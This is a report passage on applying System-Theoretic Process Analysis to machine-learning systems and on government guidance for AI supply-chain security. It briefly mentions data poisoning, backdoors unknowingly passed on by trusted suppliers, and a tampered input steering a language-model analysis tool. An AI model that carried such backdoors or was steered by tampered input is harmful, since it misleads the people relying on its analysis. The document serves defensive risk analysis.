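System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) differs most from both methods because it does not begin with a sequence of events. The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems in which an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and feedback going up. The next step is to ask whether each command would be unsafe if somebody gave it, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst looks for what could cause these unsafe cases, such as missing feedback or a controller's inaccurate model of the situation.

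*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three machine-learning systems: one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Its nine control diagrams cover data collection and model development as well as use.

Inspecting the parts of the sepsis system separately can miss hazards. Tests of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable, yet a baby could still be harmed if a doctor misunderstood an alert. Doctors control how the alerts are used if they may ignore them, but if the hospital requires doctors to follow them, the software in effect controls the doctors.

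In the supply chain for the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found a gap: developers often used datasets that another group had collected earlier, but had no channel for reporting problems back to that group. They also identified a kind of failure that conventional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining or new uses change what a system can do faster than anyone updates its safeguards. An attack tree could include such a change only if the analyst had foreseen it as a step.

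All of this takes time and access to people. The insulin study required monthly meetings with researchers for eight months, and the storyboard study used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The results depend on the analysts' judgement, and Rismani and colleagues recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether a safeguard that lowers an error rate from 5% to 1% is worth its cost.

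The three case studies concern accidents and poor decisions, not attacks. Security versions of STPA also cover commands that an attacker has inserted, and Kolb and colleagues cite a study that used one on small electrical grids. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) comes closer to the supply chain by applying STPA to a tool that uses a language model to assist safety analysis. The dangers it identified include a tampered description that steers the analysis, an unlogged call to the model, and two documents wrongly attributed to different versions of the model. Only the first needs an attacker. The analysis turns each danger into a constraint on the system, so a developer can act on it without first estimating how likely an attack is.

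### What official guidance asks for

Governments have mostly recommended practices and left the choice of diagram to the organisation. The 2022 ODNI paper says that existing frameworks for supply-chain risk are adequate and that organisations need only adjust how they apply them to machine learning. Its main recommendation is to establish provenance. Organisations should know where their data came from, how others collected and changed it, and whether an adversary could have reached it. For a pretrained model, they should also know how it was trained and who had access to it.

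The paper also recommends that organisations consider adversaries' goals and means, a basic form of threat modelling, but it does not recommend testing how a model behaves. An organisation could follow all the paper's advice and still miss a backdoor that a trusted supplier had unknowingly passed on.

Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy for NIST is a reference work on attacks and countermeasures, not a procedure. It helps with threat modelling by sorting attacks according to the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It also covers provenance measures, such as checking downloaded data against published hashes, but leaves developers to decide which tests to run.

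Under Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators should model threats, including data poisoning, and developers should document their data and models and test systems before release. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document the origin of their data, test their systems and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained components. Neither the code nor the Act requires an attack tree or a kill chain, and neither sets a maximum success rate for attacks.
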